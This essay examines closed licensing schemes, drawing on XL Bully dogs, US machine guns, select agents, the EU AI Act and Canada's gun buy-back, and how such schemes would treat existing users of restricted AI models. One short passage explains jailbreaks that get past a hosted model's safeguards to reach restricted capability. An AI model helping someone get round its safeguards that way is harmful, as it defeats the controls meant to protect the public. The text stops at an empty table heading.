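# Licensing access to dangerous AI capabilities: existing users, unregistered users and people outside the scheme

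## What a closed licensing scheme is and whom it leaves out

A licensing scheme forbids something to people in general and permits it to those who hold a licence. Governments license driving, banking, the sale of medicines and the keeping of firearms. Most of these schemes are open, meaning that anyone who meets the requirements can get a licence at any time. A closed scheme admits only existing users who are registered by a set date. Governments tend to choose closed schemes when they want a practice to die out but are unwilling or unable to take it away from everyone who depends on it, as with the register of opium smokers in Taiwan under Japanese rule. The question of who gets onto such a list now arises for artificial intelligence, because governments and AI companies have begun to decide by name who may use the most capable systems.

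### The parts of a scheme

The ban on XL Bully dogs in England and Wales is a small, complete example of a closed licensing scheme. The thing controlled is a type of dog. The authority is Defra, the British environment ministry, and the police enforce its rules. People who already owned an XL Bully could apply for a Certificate of Exemption until the end of January 2024, and the owners who got one make up the register. The cut-off date, which separates those who may keep access from those who may not gain it, was 1 February 2024. Defra warned owners in *Apply for a Certificate of Exemption to keep an XL Bully dog* (2023) that having such a dog without a certificate would be a criminal offence from that date. Certificate holders had to insure, microchip and neuter the dog, and they may not breed from it, sell it, give it away or take it out in public without a lead and muzzle. An owner without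 a certificate risks a criminal record and an unlimited fine.

The certificate in this case grants an exemption, but it functions as a licence. American law also defines licences by function. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, a licence includes a permit, a certificate, a registration, a statutory exemption or any other form of permission from an agency. So a government that bans something and then exempts a few named organisations is running a licensing scheme, even if it calls it something else.

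Schemes also differ in what they close. XL Bully owners cannot pass their dogs on, so the list of owners can only shrink, apart from additions by court order. Under the US rules in the eCFR's *Transfer and possession of machine guns*, a private person may have a machine gun only if someone lawfully possessed that gun before 19 May 1986. These guns may still change hands lawfully, so the list of owners keeps changing even though the stock of guns is closed. A closed register in the strict sense is a list of holders or users that takes no new names.

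### Four groups of people

Legacy users are the people and organisations that had access before the scheme began. When the register closes, they fall into two groups: those who registered and those who did not, whether from ignorance, distrust or lateness. A third group gets access illicitly after the cut-off date, often through diversion, in which licensed material or access is passed to someone without a licence. The fourth group consists of people and firms beyond the authority's reach, meaning those it cannot identify or cannot compel.

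An invented case includes all of these groups. A country bans a rat poison that also kills fish and dogs, and its agriculture ministry tells farmers who already have stocks to register by 31 May. One farmer registers. She keeps her drums in a locked shed, and an inspector counts them every spring. Her neighbour has two drums behind his barn and never registers, partly because he missed the notice and partly because he does not want an inspector on his land. In the autumn, a warehouse owner who has never used the poison buys a can of it from the registered farmer's hired hand, who has been stealing from her stock. Across the river, in another country, a cooperative mixes the same poison and spreads it on fields that drain into the river.

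The ministry can hold only the registered farmer to the conditions of a licence. The neighbour and the warehouse owner are unregistered users who are breaking the law, but the ministry does not know about either of them. The cooperative is breaking no law of its own country. These groups can overlap. If the hired hand had sold his can across the river, the buyer would have obtained it illicitly and would also be outside the ministry's jurisdiction. The story leaves out the farmers who would have started using the poison in later years if it had not been banned. A closed register exists largely for their sake, but they are not among the four groups because they have no access.

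Existing users who don't register in time may be unable to do so later. Hertsmere Borough Council, in *XL Bullys*, tells dog owners who missed the deadline that they now hold their dogs illegally and must ask the police for advice. The council cannot issue a certificate or help them get a court order.

### The AI vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer or working code. Developers train it on very large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the model's parts. A finished model is, for practical purposes, a file of these numbers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) puts their count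 in the billions. Most important for licensing, it notes that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reported that the most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to create and only a tiny fraction of that to use, so many more people could afford to misuse such a model than to build it.

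People can use a model either through its provider's servers or by running it themselves. The leading American companies have mostly kept their weights private. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how they run the models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. This is called hosted access. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can log it, refuse it or cut the customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model privately. The best open-weight models tend to trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

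A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from causing harm. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it declines dangerous requests, and place others around it, such as a filter that scans questions and answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. *License to model* (2026), from the law firm HSF Kramer, describes Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic offers to the public, as essentially the company's more restricted model Mythos with safety guardrails built in. If that is right, a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 gives a member of the public some of what Anthropic meant to keep for selected users. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the outside filter, so they don't need a jailbreak to get past it.

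Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. In March 2023, Stanford University researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 by training Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model. Anderljung and colleagues, who describe the case, add that later research found the imitation weaker than the original. Even so, the Stanford researchers had transferred some ability from OpenAI's model to Meta's without access to the stronger model's weights.

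### The 2023 proposal and what came after

*Frontier AI Regulation* was an early and influential argument for licensing AI. Its 24 authors, who came from AI companies, universities and research institutes, wrote about "frontier" models, meaning highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They thought these models would be hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training or after release, safeguards fail against determined users, and models spread through publication, theft or imitation to "unregulable actors like criminals and adversary governments". They proposed safety standards for developers and reporting duties so that regulators could see what companies were building. To make companies comply, they considered penalties after the fact and government licences, which would be stricter and more preventive.

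Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and thought that requiring one for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that regulation can entrench established companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply. They therefore had in mind an open licence, which any newcomer who met the standards would get. One of their precedents was the US Federal Select Agent Program, which accepts applications from new laboratories. It requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

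By the middle of 2026 access to some AI models was being restricted in practice, though in a less orderly way. A presidential order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the US government and expressly created no licensing requirement. Later that month the Commerce Department demanded a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" before making it available to the general public. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, has a title that fairly describes these events, though Conner is a critic of the administration. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the government had still not published its framework, so outsiders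 could not tell which models it covered. A list of trusted partners resembles a closed register to somebody who is not on it and has no published standard to meet, although the list has no cut-off date and the government can add to it at any time.

### Where an AI licence can attach

An AI licence could apply at several points, because different people make a model, release it, use it and hold its weights. Who is left outside the scheme depends on which point is chosen. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides licensing into hardware, training and deployment. For example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring government permission for training, for the release of weights and for access through an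 API.

A licence to train a model would apply to developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest it could require them to protect the model against theft and to assess its risks before a training run begins. The regulator needs a threshold above which a training run requires a licence, and the same paper mentions around 10^26 arithmetic operations as a possible first one. The scheme does not cover developers in other countries or anyone who trains below the threshold, which may include someone who distils a large model into a small one. It also does not cover people who only use models, or models finished before the rule took effect.

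A licence to release a model works like the approval of a new medicine. It does not cover what happens before release. Much can happen in that time. Anderljung and colleagues note that companies first use new models internally and test them with small groups, and that thieves can take a model before its public release. The licence also leaves out foreign models and models already published. The voluntary American framework for reviewing models before release has the same gap for foreign models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not apply to open models and depends on developers' cooperation. It quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China.

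A licence to use a model applies to the customer, which makes it the form of AI licensing closest to the old registers of smokers and gun owners. A provider of hosted access can check each customer against a list. AI companies run programmes like this, called trusted access, that give verified users abilities the companies withhold from the general public. However, the check doesn't cover people who run open-weight models at home or customers of foreign providers that keep no list, and a person using a borrowed or stolen account passes it.

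Finally, a licence could cover possession of the weights, treating them much as the Select Agent Program treats a germ. Rozenshtein shows that when export law supplies the licence, it can affect an odd set of people. A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users at home or abroad. It would affect company employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents, and some of them may be the researchers best placed to repair the model's safeguards. For an open-weight model, the same licence would apply to everyone with a copy of the file, and no authority has a full list of them.

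A government can combine these licences, as in Smith's example, and can grant them for an activity or to a company as a whole.

### Held, used or copied

The rat poison in the invented country was an object. Only one person can have a given drum, a stolen drum leaves a gap on the shelf, and an inspector can count the drums or take them away. Suppose instead that farmers never had the poison and hired a contractor to spread it. They would be using a service, so they would hold nothing that anyone could seize, and the contractor could end their access by refusing to come. Or suppose the farmers were given the recipe. Whoever gives away a recipe still has it, so no gap appears on any shelf. The recipient still needs ingredients, just as a person with a model's weights needs computing power.

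AI models reach people as hosted services or as files. Hosted services fit awkwardly into laws written for objects. Export controls, for example, assume that an item moves from one country to another, but *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Tech Policy Press) notes that a hosted model's weights stay in the United States and only access to the capability crosses the border. Open-weight models are distributed as files, and developers lose control of them once the weights are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

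A developer can also start by giving a model's weights only to people it has approved. When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the weights. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

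## Cut-off dates and the treatment of existing users

On the day a licensing scheme begins, some people already have the AI capabilities it controls. The government can license them for life, give them a fixed period to comply, buy them out, withdraw their access at once, or write rules that do not mention them. People who hear about the scheme early will change their behaviour before the cut-off date, depending on which option the government picks.

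### Five choices

A licence for life costs the government little and gives existing users a reason to register, because they can then keep what they have. The public remains exposed to the hazard until the last licensed user dies or stops. Such a licence also makes early access valuable. In the invented country where registered farmers may keep their rat poison, anyone who heard rumours of the ban had a reason to stockpile it. That reason is stronger if holders may later sell, as American owners of machine guns from before the 1986 cut-off may. Countries have applied a cut-off date to themselves in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967.

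A government can reduce the rush by stopping new acquisitions before registration closes. Ministers did this with XL Bully dogs by making it illegal to sell or breed them from 31 December 2023, a month before the deadline for certificates. A government can also set the cut-off date in the past, but then people who bought lawfully after that date would not count as existing users.

A grace period gives existing users time to meet the new rules or wind down, but everyone else goes without the rules' protection until the period ends. Users' incentive to prepare depends on whether they believe the government will keep to the deadline, because those who expect an extension are better off waiting.

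Taxpayers bear the cost of a compulsory buy-back. Australia bought newly banned rifles and shotguns from their owners after the Port Arthur shooting of 1996. If the government announces a generous price too early, people will buy the item to resell it to the government. A buy-back also works only if the seller no longer has the item afterwards. Somebody who sold the government a file of model weights could keep a copy, so the government would be paying while relying on the seller's promise to delete it.

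Immediate withdrawal protects the public soonest, at least in principle, and puts the whole burden on users. Since no licence will be offered, nobody has a reason to stock up in the hope of getting one, but people who already have a stock have a strong incentive to hide it. Users who depend on what is withdrawn may turn to illicit suppliers, a worry that also arose when the United States closed its narcotic clinics in the 1920s.

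The last option is to regulate only new sales, transfers or releases without mentioning existing holders, who carry on as before. This is the easiest rule to pass because nobody loses anything, but it encourages holders to avoid any event that would bring them under the scheme. American laboratories worked under this kind of rule for almost six years.

### Dangerous pathogens in American laboratories

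In April 1996 Congress passed an antiterrorism act that required the federal health department to regulate transfers of "select agents", the germs and toxins that the Select Agent Program controls. The department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote the rule, *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996), which took effect on 15 April 1997. To send or receive a listed agent, a laboratory had to register, show that it met the safety standard for that agent, and accept inspections. For each shipment, sender and recipient filled in a form with their registration numbers, the agent, the amount and its intended use. A copy went to a central repository that law enforcement could consult, and falsifying the form was a federal crime.

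The CDC wanted to protect the public without hindering legitimate research or building a large new federal apparatus. It received 67 written responses to its proposal, most of them favourable. A few commenters raised concerns, including that the rule would not protect against terrorism.

A laboratory did not have to tell the CDC about anthrax bacteria it had kept in a freezer since the 1980s if it neither sent nor received any. Staff at a registered laboratory could also pass samples around a single site without the federal form, as long as the laboratory kept its own record. The scheme therefore gave the government a record of movements from April 1997 onwards, but not an inventory, which would have been more useful for tracing a theft or an attack.

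In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded with the Patriot Act that year and a bioterrorism act in 2002. *Regulation of Select Agents and Toxins in the U.S*, by CDC official Bane (2015), includes both in its timeline of the programme. The 2002 act extended the rules from transfer to possession and use. The Department of Health and Human Services' interim rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), took effect on 7 February 2003 and required laboratories to register simply for having a listed agent. They also needed a security plan, an emergency plan, training and records, and the Justice Department carried out security checks. The Department of Agriculture wrote parallel rules for agents that threaten animals and plants.

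Existing holders entered the scheme in stages. CDC's *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)* distinguishes notification, in which a laboratory told the government what it had, from registration, which put it under the full rules. The FAQ includes a question about whether a laboratory can still notify, which suggests that some were late. The interim rule phased in its requirements on different dates, but the schedule was still too fast. In November 2003, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005), both departments changed their rules to allow provisional registration certificates and provisional grants of access, which in effect created a second grace period. The departments published their final rules in March 2005, more than three years after the letters.

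The 2002 rule also dealt with people who acquire dangerous agents by accident. A hospital laboratory testing a patient's sample, for example, may find plague bacteria in it. HHS exempted such laboratories from most of the rules if they reported the most dangerous agents immediately and, within seven days, destroyed the sample or sent it to an eligible facility. A scheme that permanently closed its register at the cut-off date would have made no provision for a laboratory that later acquired an agent through no fault of its own.

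Registration of possession still misses holders who do not know what they have. Both forms of the smallpox virus were on the 2002 list, but in July 2014 government scientists clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials of the virus from the 1950s. The people who knew about the vials had left decades before, so nobody had deliberately kept them off the register. Registration also does not stop a listed person from misusing what they lawfully hold. The FBI concluded in August 2008 that a scientist who worked with anthrax bacteria at an Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, though he died before any trial.

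### AI models already on the market in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly places duties on companies that provide AI and does not license individual users. It also covers products that already existed, and Article 111 sets several different rules for them. The article distinguishes general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, from AI systems, which are products built to be used. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the article in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints the old and new wording together.

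| Already on the market | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Provider must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Provider must mark outputs as AI-made by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
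| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Provider and user must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

The exemption for high-risk systems does not cover the practices the Act bans outright. Those bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (European Commission, 2025) and cover both old and new systems. The 2026 amendment added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Europe required systems to be withdrawn from these uses with a few months' notice.

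General-purpose models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 got a grace period. A model is placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether by download, through an API or inside an app. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider releasing a model from 2 August 2025 onwards had to comply from that day. The provider's duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. A model released in July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, by which time it will be two years old and few people may still be using it.

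Some of these duties are hard to meet for a model that already exists. A provider may no longer have full records of its training data, and it cannot easily remove material from a finished model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines do not require providers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn anything, where that is impossible. Providers must disclose and justify any gaps in their information, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). So even in 2027, the requirements will be less demanding for an old model than for a new one.

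The next question is whether a model that has been changed still counts as the same model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) explains the guidelines on this point. If the original provider does a new large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds a model's general abilities, the result is a new model and the new rules apply. Later training by the same provider does not seem to create a new model. Anyone else who modifies a model usually becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If training the original took 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^24.

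Earlier working documents also applied the one-third test to original providers. Clifford Chance notes that the test no longer appears to apply to them, but warns that the guidelines are not binding and leave questions open. If that reading is right, a provider could make an old model considerably more capable through later training and still have until August 2027 to comply. The gap will close on that date, so it matters less than a permanent exemption would.

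The exemption for high-risk systems can be permanent. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin stays outside them until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the cut-off date may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional certification, as long as the design stays unchanged.

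Suppose a company first sells a program for screening job applicants in November 2027. It could still sell that program to private employers in 2031 without meeting the high-risk rules, while a competitor that makes its first sale in January 2028 must meet them all. The exemption applies to the design, so the number of exempt copies can grow after the cut-off date, unlike under an exemption for individual dogs or guns. This gives companies a strong reason to make a first sale before December 2027. They also have a reason to avoid redesigning the program afterwards, even to make it safer, because a significant change would require a full conformity assessment. Many software companies may lose the exemption anyway because they update their products so often.

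The cut-off date has also moved. The original text set it at 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days earlier, and postponed it by 16 months for listed uses and by two years for regulated products. The reasons given in its preamble are that technical standards were late and that national authorities were appointed late. Companies could hardly have complied with standards that did not exist. Still, companies that had waited did better than those that had spent money preparing for August 2026, and every system first sold during the extension will count as an existing one.

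### Model registries

The EU's rules apply to a provider whether or not its model is on a list. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes starting with a list, with each government keeping a database of the most capable models. Developers would report a model before releasing it, giving its size, the computation and data used in training, its security measures and its test results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The registry would impose no licence or safety standard. Governments would enforce it through fines set as a percentage of turnover and by requiring businesses that use frontier models to check that the models are registered.

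The proposal sets its registration threshold above most models released before its publication in September 2024, but low enough to cover the next generation. This spares developers from reconstructing old records, and the risk of exempting older models seems small if each generation is much more capable than the last. But if a government adopted the same threshold today, two years' worth of models above it would already be in use, and their developers could not meet a duty to register before release. The government would have to either raise the threshold, which would exempt those models, or give their developers a deadline to register late.

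A late entry would also not show who has already downloaded a model. Businesses' duty to check for registration helps with companies that buy AI services openly but does little about private copies of open-weight models.

It is also easy to overlook developers whose models are finished or in training on the cut-off date but not yet released. The EU required these developers to notify the Commission, even if they had begun training before the rules took effect. According to Clifford Chance, providers had to do so within two weeks of 2 August 2025 if they had trained, were training or planned to train a model above the threshold for serious risk (10^25 operations) for release after that date.

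### When access becomes a right

A government that withdraws existing access may have to defend itself in court. In the United States, the main constraint is the constitutional requirement of due process. The government may not take away a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedures, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. For a licensing scheme, the question is when access starts to count as property.

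Mark and Scher use *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) to assess whether AI developers have a protected property interest. David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract, and the university did not renew it or say why. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because his contract gave him a job for only one year. To have a property interest, a person needs a "legitimate claim of entitlement", and merely hoping that an arrangement will continue is not enough. Mark and Scher conclude that a developer probably has no protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, though money already spent on preparing a training run might support a claim. They advise lawmakers to state exactly when an entitlement begins and to issue licences that lapse unless renewed, since a licence for life creates an entitlement with no end date.

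The government generally needs to give licence holders a hearing before taking their licences away. Georgia used to suspend the driving licence of any uninsured motorist involved in an accident who did not post security for possible damages, without first considering whether the motorist might be at fault. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Courts now weigh three factors, following *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the importance of the private interest, the risk of mistakes under the current procedure and how far better safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. The Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food before a hearing, and Mark and Scher expect judges to accept the same for an AI model that poses an imminent danger. The government would need evidence of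 the emergency.

Both the developer of a hosted model and its customers might bring a due process claim. The developer has the stronger case, especially if it has a licence and paying customers. A customer usually has only a contract with the developer. If that contract lets the developer close the account at will, the customer is in much the same position as Roth after his one-year contract ended. If the developer closes the account on its own initiative, the customer has no due process claim, because the Constitution's due process clauses restrain governments, not private firms. But if the federal government licensed users directly, a security researcher with a licence to use a restricted model could cite *Bell v. Burson* when an official tried to revoke it.

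Someone who has downloaded a model's weights often has the developer's written permission to use them, so an order to delete that copy looks much more like taking property than closing an account does. The holder probably could not object on free speech grounds, since Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely does not protect weights, although it likely protects the algorithms behind them. A due process claim would also be of limited help. The Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that a rule affecting a large number of people does not require an individual hearing for each of them. If Congress banned everyone from possessing a certain model, the holders would have had a say through elections, and each would get a trial only if prosecuted. A holder might still claim compensation under the constitutional rule against taking private property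 for public use without payment. Mark and Scher raise but do not resolve that possibility for developers who have invested in a model.

The three *Mathews* factors also apply differently to hosted accounts and downloaded weights. An official can restore a wrongly suspended hosted account the next day, so a short suspension before a hearing does limited damage unless a business depends on the model hour by hour. A mistaken order to delete downloaded weights can also be reversed if another copy survives. But if a holder has spent months adapting the model and the order destroys the only adapted copy, no later hearing can restore it, so a court would have more reason to require the hearing first.

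## Getting existing users to register and counting those who do not

Licences for life, grace periods and buy-backs all depend on existing users coming forward. Some will not, and the licensing authority then has to estimate how many have not registered. The two problems are connected because an unregistered person's chance of getting caught depends partly on how many others the police are looking for, and the police rarely know that number.

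### The choice to register

An owner deciding whether to register is making a kind of bet. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch an owner who stays unregistered, and F the penalty. Let b be the benefit of legal status, c the cost of registering in money and time, and r the expected loss from being known to the state. The owner registers when

p·F + b > c + r

The left side is what the owner gains by registering, and the right side is what it costs.

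Suppose a man owns a rifle that his government has just restricted. He puts his chance of getting caught at 2% and the penalty at $5,000. Legal status is worth nothing to him, and registering costs $50 in fees and lost time. He also thinks there is a 10% chance that a later government will use the list to confiscate his rifle, which is worth $2,000, so r is $200. Registering would save him $100 in expected penalties and cost him $250, so he would register only if p rose above 5%.

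The government could also leave p at 2% and either raise the penalty above $12,500 or offer the owner a benefit worth more than $150. Abolishing the fee would not be enough, because r alone is twice the expected penalty. A credible promise never to confiscate registered rifles would work, since it would reduce r to zero. Raising F may lower p, because prosecutors and juries may hesitate to ruin somebody over paperwork. Higher penalties may therefore be less effective than the other options, even though they look like the cheapest.

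Here, p covers the whole time the owner keeps the rifle. An annual risk of 0.5% adds up to about 5% over ten years, so someone who plans to keep a rifle for life has more reason to register than someone who plans to get rid of it soon. An owner who thinks there is a 50% chance that a court will strike down the restriction before any prosecution will count only half the penalty.

Some people register because the law requires it, and others refuse on principle, regardless of the calculation. People who never heard about the deadline, like the farmer who missed the notice about rat poison, make no choice. The calculation still helps predict who won't register. Owners who have criminal records or got the item illegally have the largest r, so the people who register tend to be those who worry the police least.

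Whether existing users of AI models register depends mostly on how they get access. Suppose a security tester earns an extra $1,000 a year by using a restricted model. If the model is hosted and she must register to keep using it, the benefit of registering, b, is at least $1,000, and she will probably register even if she expects no penalty for not doing so. If she already has the weights, they work just as well without a licence, so b is close to zero. Her decision then depends on the chance of being caught, p, which is small if she runs the model on her own computers. A provider of hosted access can therefore expect most existing users to identify themselves, while a government that wanted to register people holding weights would have to rely on enforcement or pay them to come forward.

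### Haynes and the 1968 amnesty

American gun law once made r so large for some owners that the Supreme Court intervened. The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxed machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, silencers and similar weapons, and required owners to register them. Existing owners had 60 days. Eric M. Larson, a critic of the register, wrote in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review* in 2000 that officials accepted late registrations for many years, treating them like overdue taxes but without a fine.

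By the 1960s, people who had followed the Act's rules when they made, imported or received a weapon did not have to register their possession separately, so the duty to register fell mainly on people who had got their weapons illegally. They had to give the government their name and address, describe the weapon, state where they kept it and disclose any felony convictions. Failing to register was a crime, and so was possessing an unregistered weapon.

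Prosecutors in Texas charged Haynes with the possession offence. He invoked the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haynes v. United States* (1968), Justice Harlan accepted the defence and reversed the conviction. The government had argued that Haynes's crime was accepting a gun that no earlier holder had registered, so his own failure to register was irrelevant. Harlan concluded that possessing an unregistered gun and failing to register it were really the same offence, so Haynes could have avoided the charge only by reporting himself.

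The government also pointed out that some people had to register without having broken the law, such as the finder of a lost gun. The Court agreed that such cases existed, so it did not strike the provisions down altogether. But it thought these cases uncommon, and held that anyone who properly claimed the privilege had a full defence. It also declined the government's suggestion to preserve the system by restricting how officials used the information. The decision did not give anyone a right to keep a machine gun, and Harlan stressed that Congress could still regulate and tax firearms.

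In the registration model, Haynes's problem was that r contained the same penalty as F. If an owner has a 50% chance of being prosecuted after registering and a 2% chance of getting caught otherwise, raising the penalty makes registration less attractive, because it adds 25 times as much to the expected penalty for registering as to the expected penalty for not registering. A government in this position has to offer immunity if it wants people to register.

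Congress did so that October in the Gun Control Act of 1968. The transitional provision, printed in the *Internal Revenue Code*, gave everyone with an unregistered weapon 30 days, from 2 November to 1 December, to register it. Prosecutors could not use the information owners gave, directly or indirectly, as evidence of any earlier or concurrent crime, but they could still prosecute owners for giving false information. Owners did not have to provide fingerprints or photographs during the amnesty.

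After the amnesty, Congress required makers, manufacturers and importers to register new weapons, and required anyone transferring a weapon to register it to the recipient before handing it over. A person holding an unregistered weapon could no longer register it, so the law no longer compelled that person to confess. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new law against a challenge from recipients of hand grenades, who argued that supplying a photograph and fingerprints might incriminate them later. The Court replied that the Fifth Amendment does not protect "a career of crime about to be launched". It also relied on the government's assurance that, in practice, officials did not share the register with state or other federal authorities.

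Congress thus removed the constitutional problem partly by closing the register to existing holders. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration* (2007) explains that if an owner missed the amnesty, the weapon became contraband, which the owner could surrender but never register. Possession carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Such an owner can never obtain b and must now choose between giving up the weapon and hiding it.

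The 1968 Act lets the Treasury reopen the register by declaring further amnesties of up to 90 days each. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which keeps the register, says in *Registration of NFA Firearms* that there have been none, mainly because an amnesty could jeopardise pending investigations and prosecutions. But according to Larson, the bureau went on registering some weapons for years after 1968 without publishing the required notice, a practice that the Treasury's inspector general later thought might have been illegal.

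Repeated amnesties, like extended grace periods, encourage people to put off registering. But if a register never reopens, people who missed one deadline may stay hidden for life. Taiwan's Japanese rulers reopened registration for opium smokers in 1929, more than three decades after they took control of the island.

Larson reports that owners registered about 65,000 weapons in the 1968 amnesty, but ATF's own figure had fallen to 57,223 by 1996. He says this was partly because ATF removed collectors' items from the scheme. Nobody knows how many weapons went unregistered, so we can't tell from either figure whether the amnesty succeeded. Larson also reports an estimate that the register still listed dead people as the owners of more than 100,000 weapons.

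The missing total also makes p hard to estimate. The inspector general found that ATF seized 3,030 weapons of the controlled kinds in 2006, some of them registered. Even if all had been unregistered, the annual risk of seizure would have been 10% with 30,000 unregistered weapons in the country and 0.1% with 3 million. To judge whether enforcement is strong enough to make people register, officials need some idea of how many have not.

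### Registration drives and their denominators

The usual measure of a registration drive is the number of items declared divided by the number that owners should have declared. Officials can count the declarations, but the second number is nearly always an estimate, often made by an interested party.

Canada has run the most recent large drive to get existing owners to declare their guns. Its government has banned about 2,500 types of firearm since May 2020, and individual owners could declare theirs between 19 January and 31 March 2026 to claim compensation. Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026) said the program would process declarations mostly in the order received, as far as the money allowed. Taking part was voluntary, but anyone who kept a banned gun after the amnesty ended could lose their firearms licence and face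 prosecution.

Owners reported 22,251 firearms in the first week, according to *Feds say more than 22,000 firearms reported in first week* (Bronskill, 2026). They had declared more than 68,000 by the deadline, about a third of them in the first of the ten weeks. The total was about half of the roughly 136,000 guns that the government expected to pay for with the almost $250 million it had set aside. The number of guns the government could pay for may differ from the number people owned. Canada stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so it had no current list to check the declarations against for many of the banned models.

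The budget works out at roughly $1,800 a gun, a large benefit (b) compared with the fees and paperwork in most registration schemes. But owners have to give up the gun to get the money, so their net benefit is the payment minus what the gun is worth to them. An owner who values a rifle at $2,500 would lose $700 by accepting the offer.

Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), issued in June, gives a total of more than 142,000 firearms, including about 12,000 collected from businesses in an earlier phase and 61,900 that businesses claimed for in a second one. Dividing this total by 136,000 would give a misleading success rate of over 100%, because the total includes businesses' firearms and the 136,000 was a forecast for the individual programme.

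In October, *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026), from the Ottawa news outlet Blacklock's Reporter, put the share at 41%, citing government records. That percentage is of little use here without its denominator. The implied total is about 166,000 guns if the numerator is the 68,000 that individuals declared, but about 346,000 if it is the 142,000 from individuals and businesses together.

The Canadian government also made it less risky for gun owners to wait. The amnesty was due to end on 30 October 2026, but in June ministers extended it until 90 days after the Supreme Court of Canada rules on a challenge to the 2020 ban, probably in 2027. They did not reopen the compensation programme, so owners who had not joined it could no longer get compensation, but they could keep their guns without fear of prosecution until the amnesty ended.

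The table compares Canada's drive with four earlier ones.

| Drive | Came forward | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
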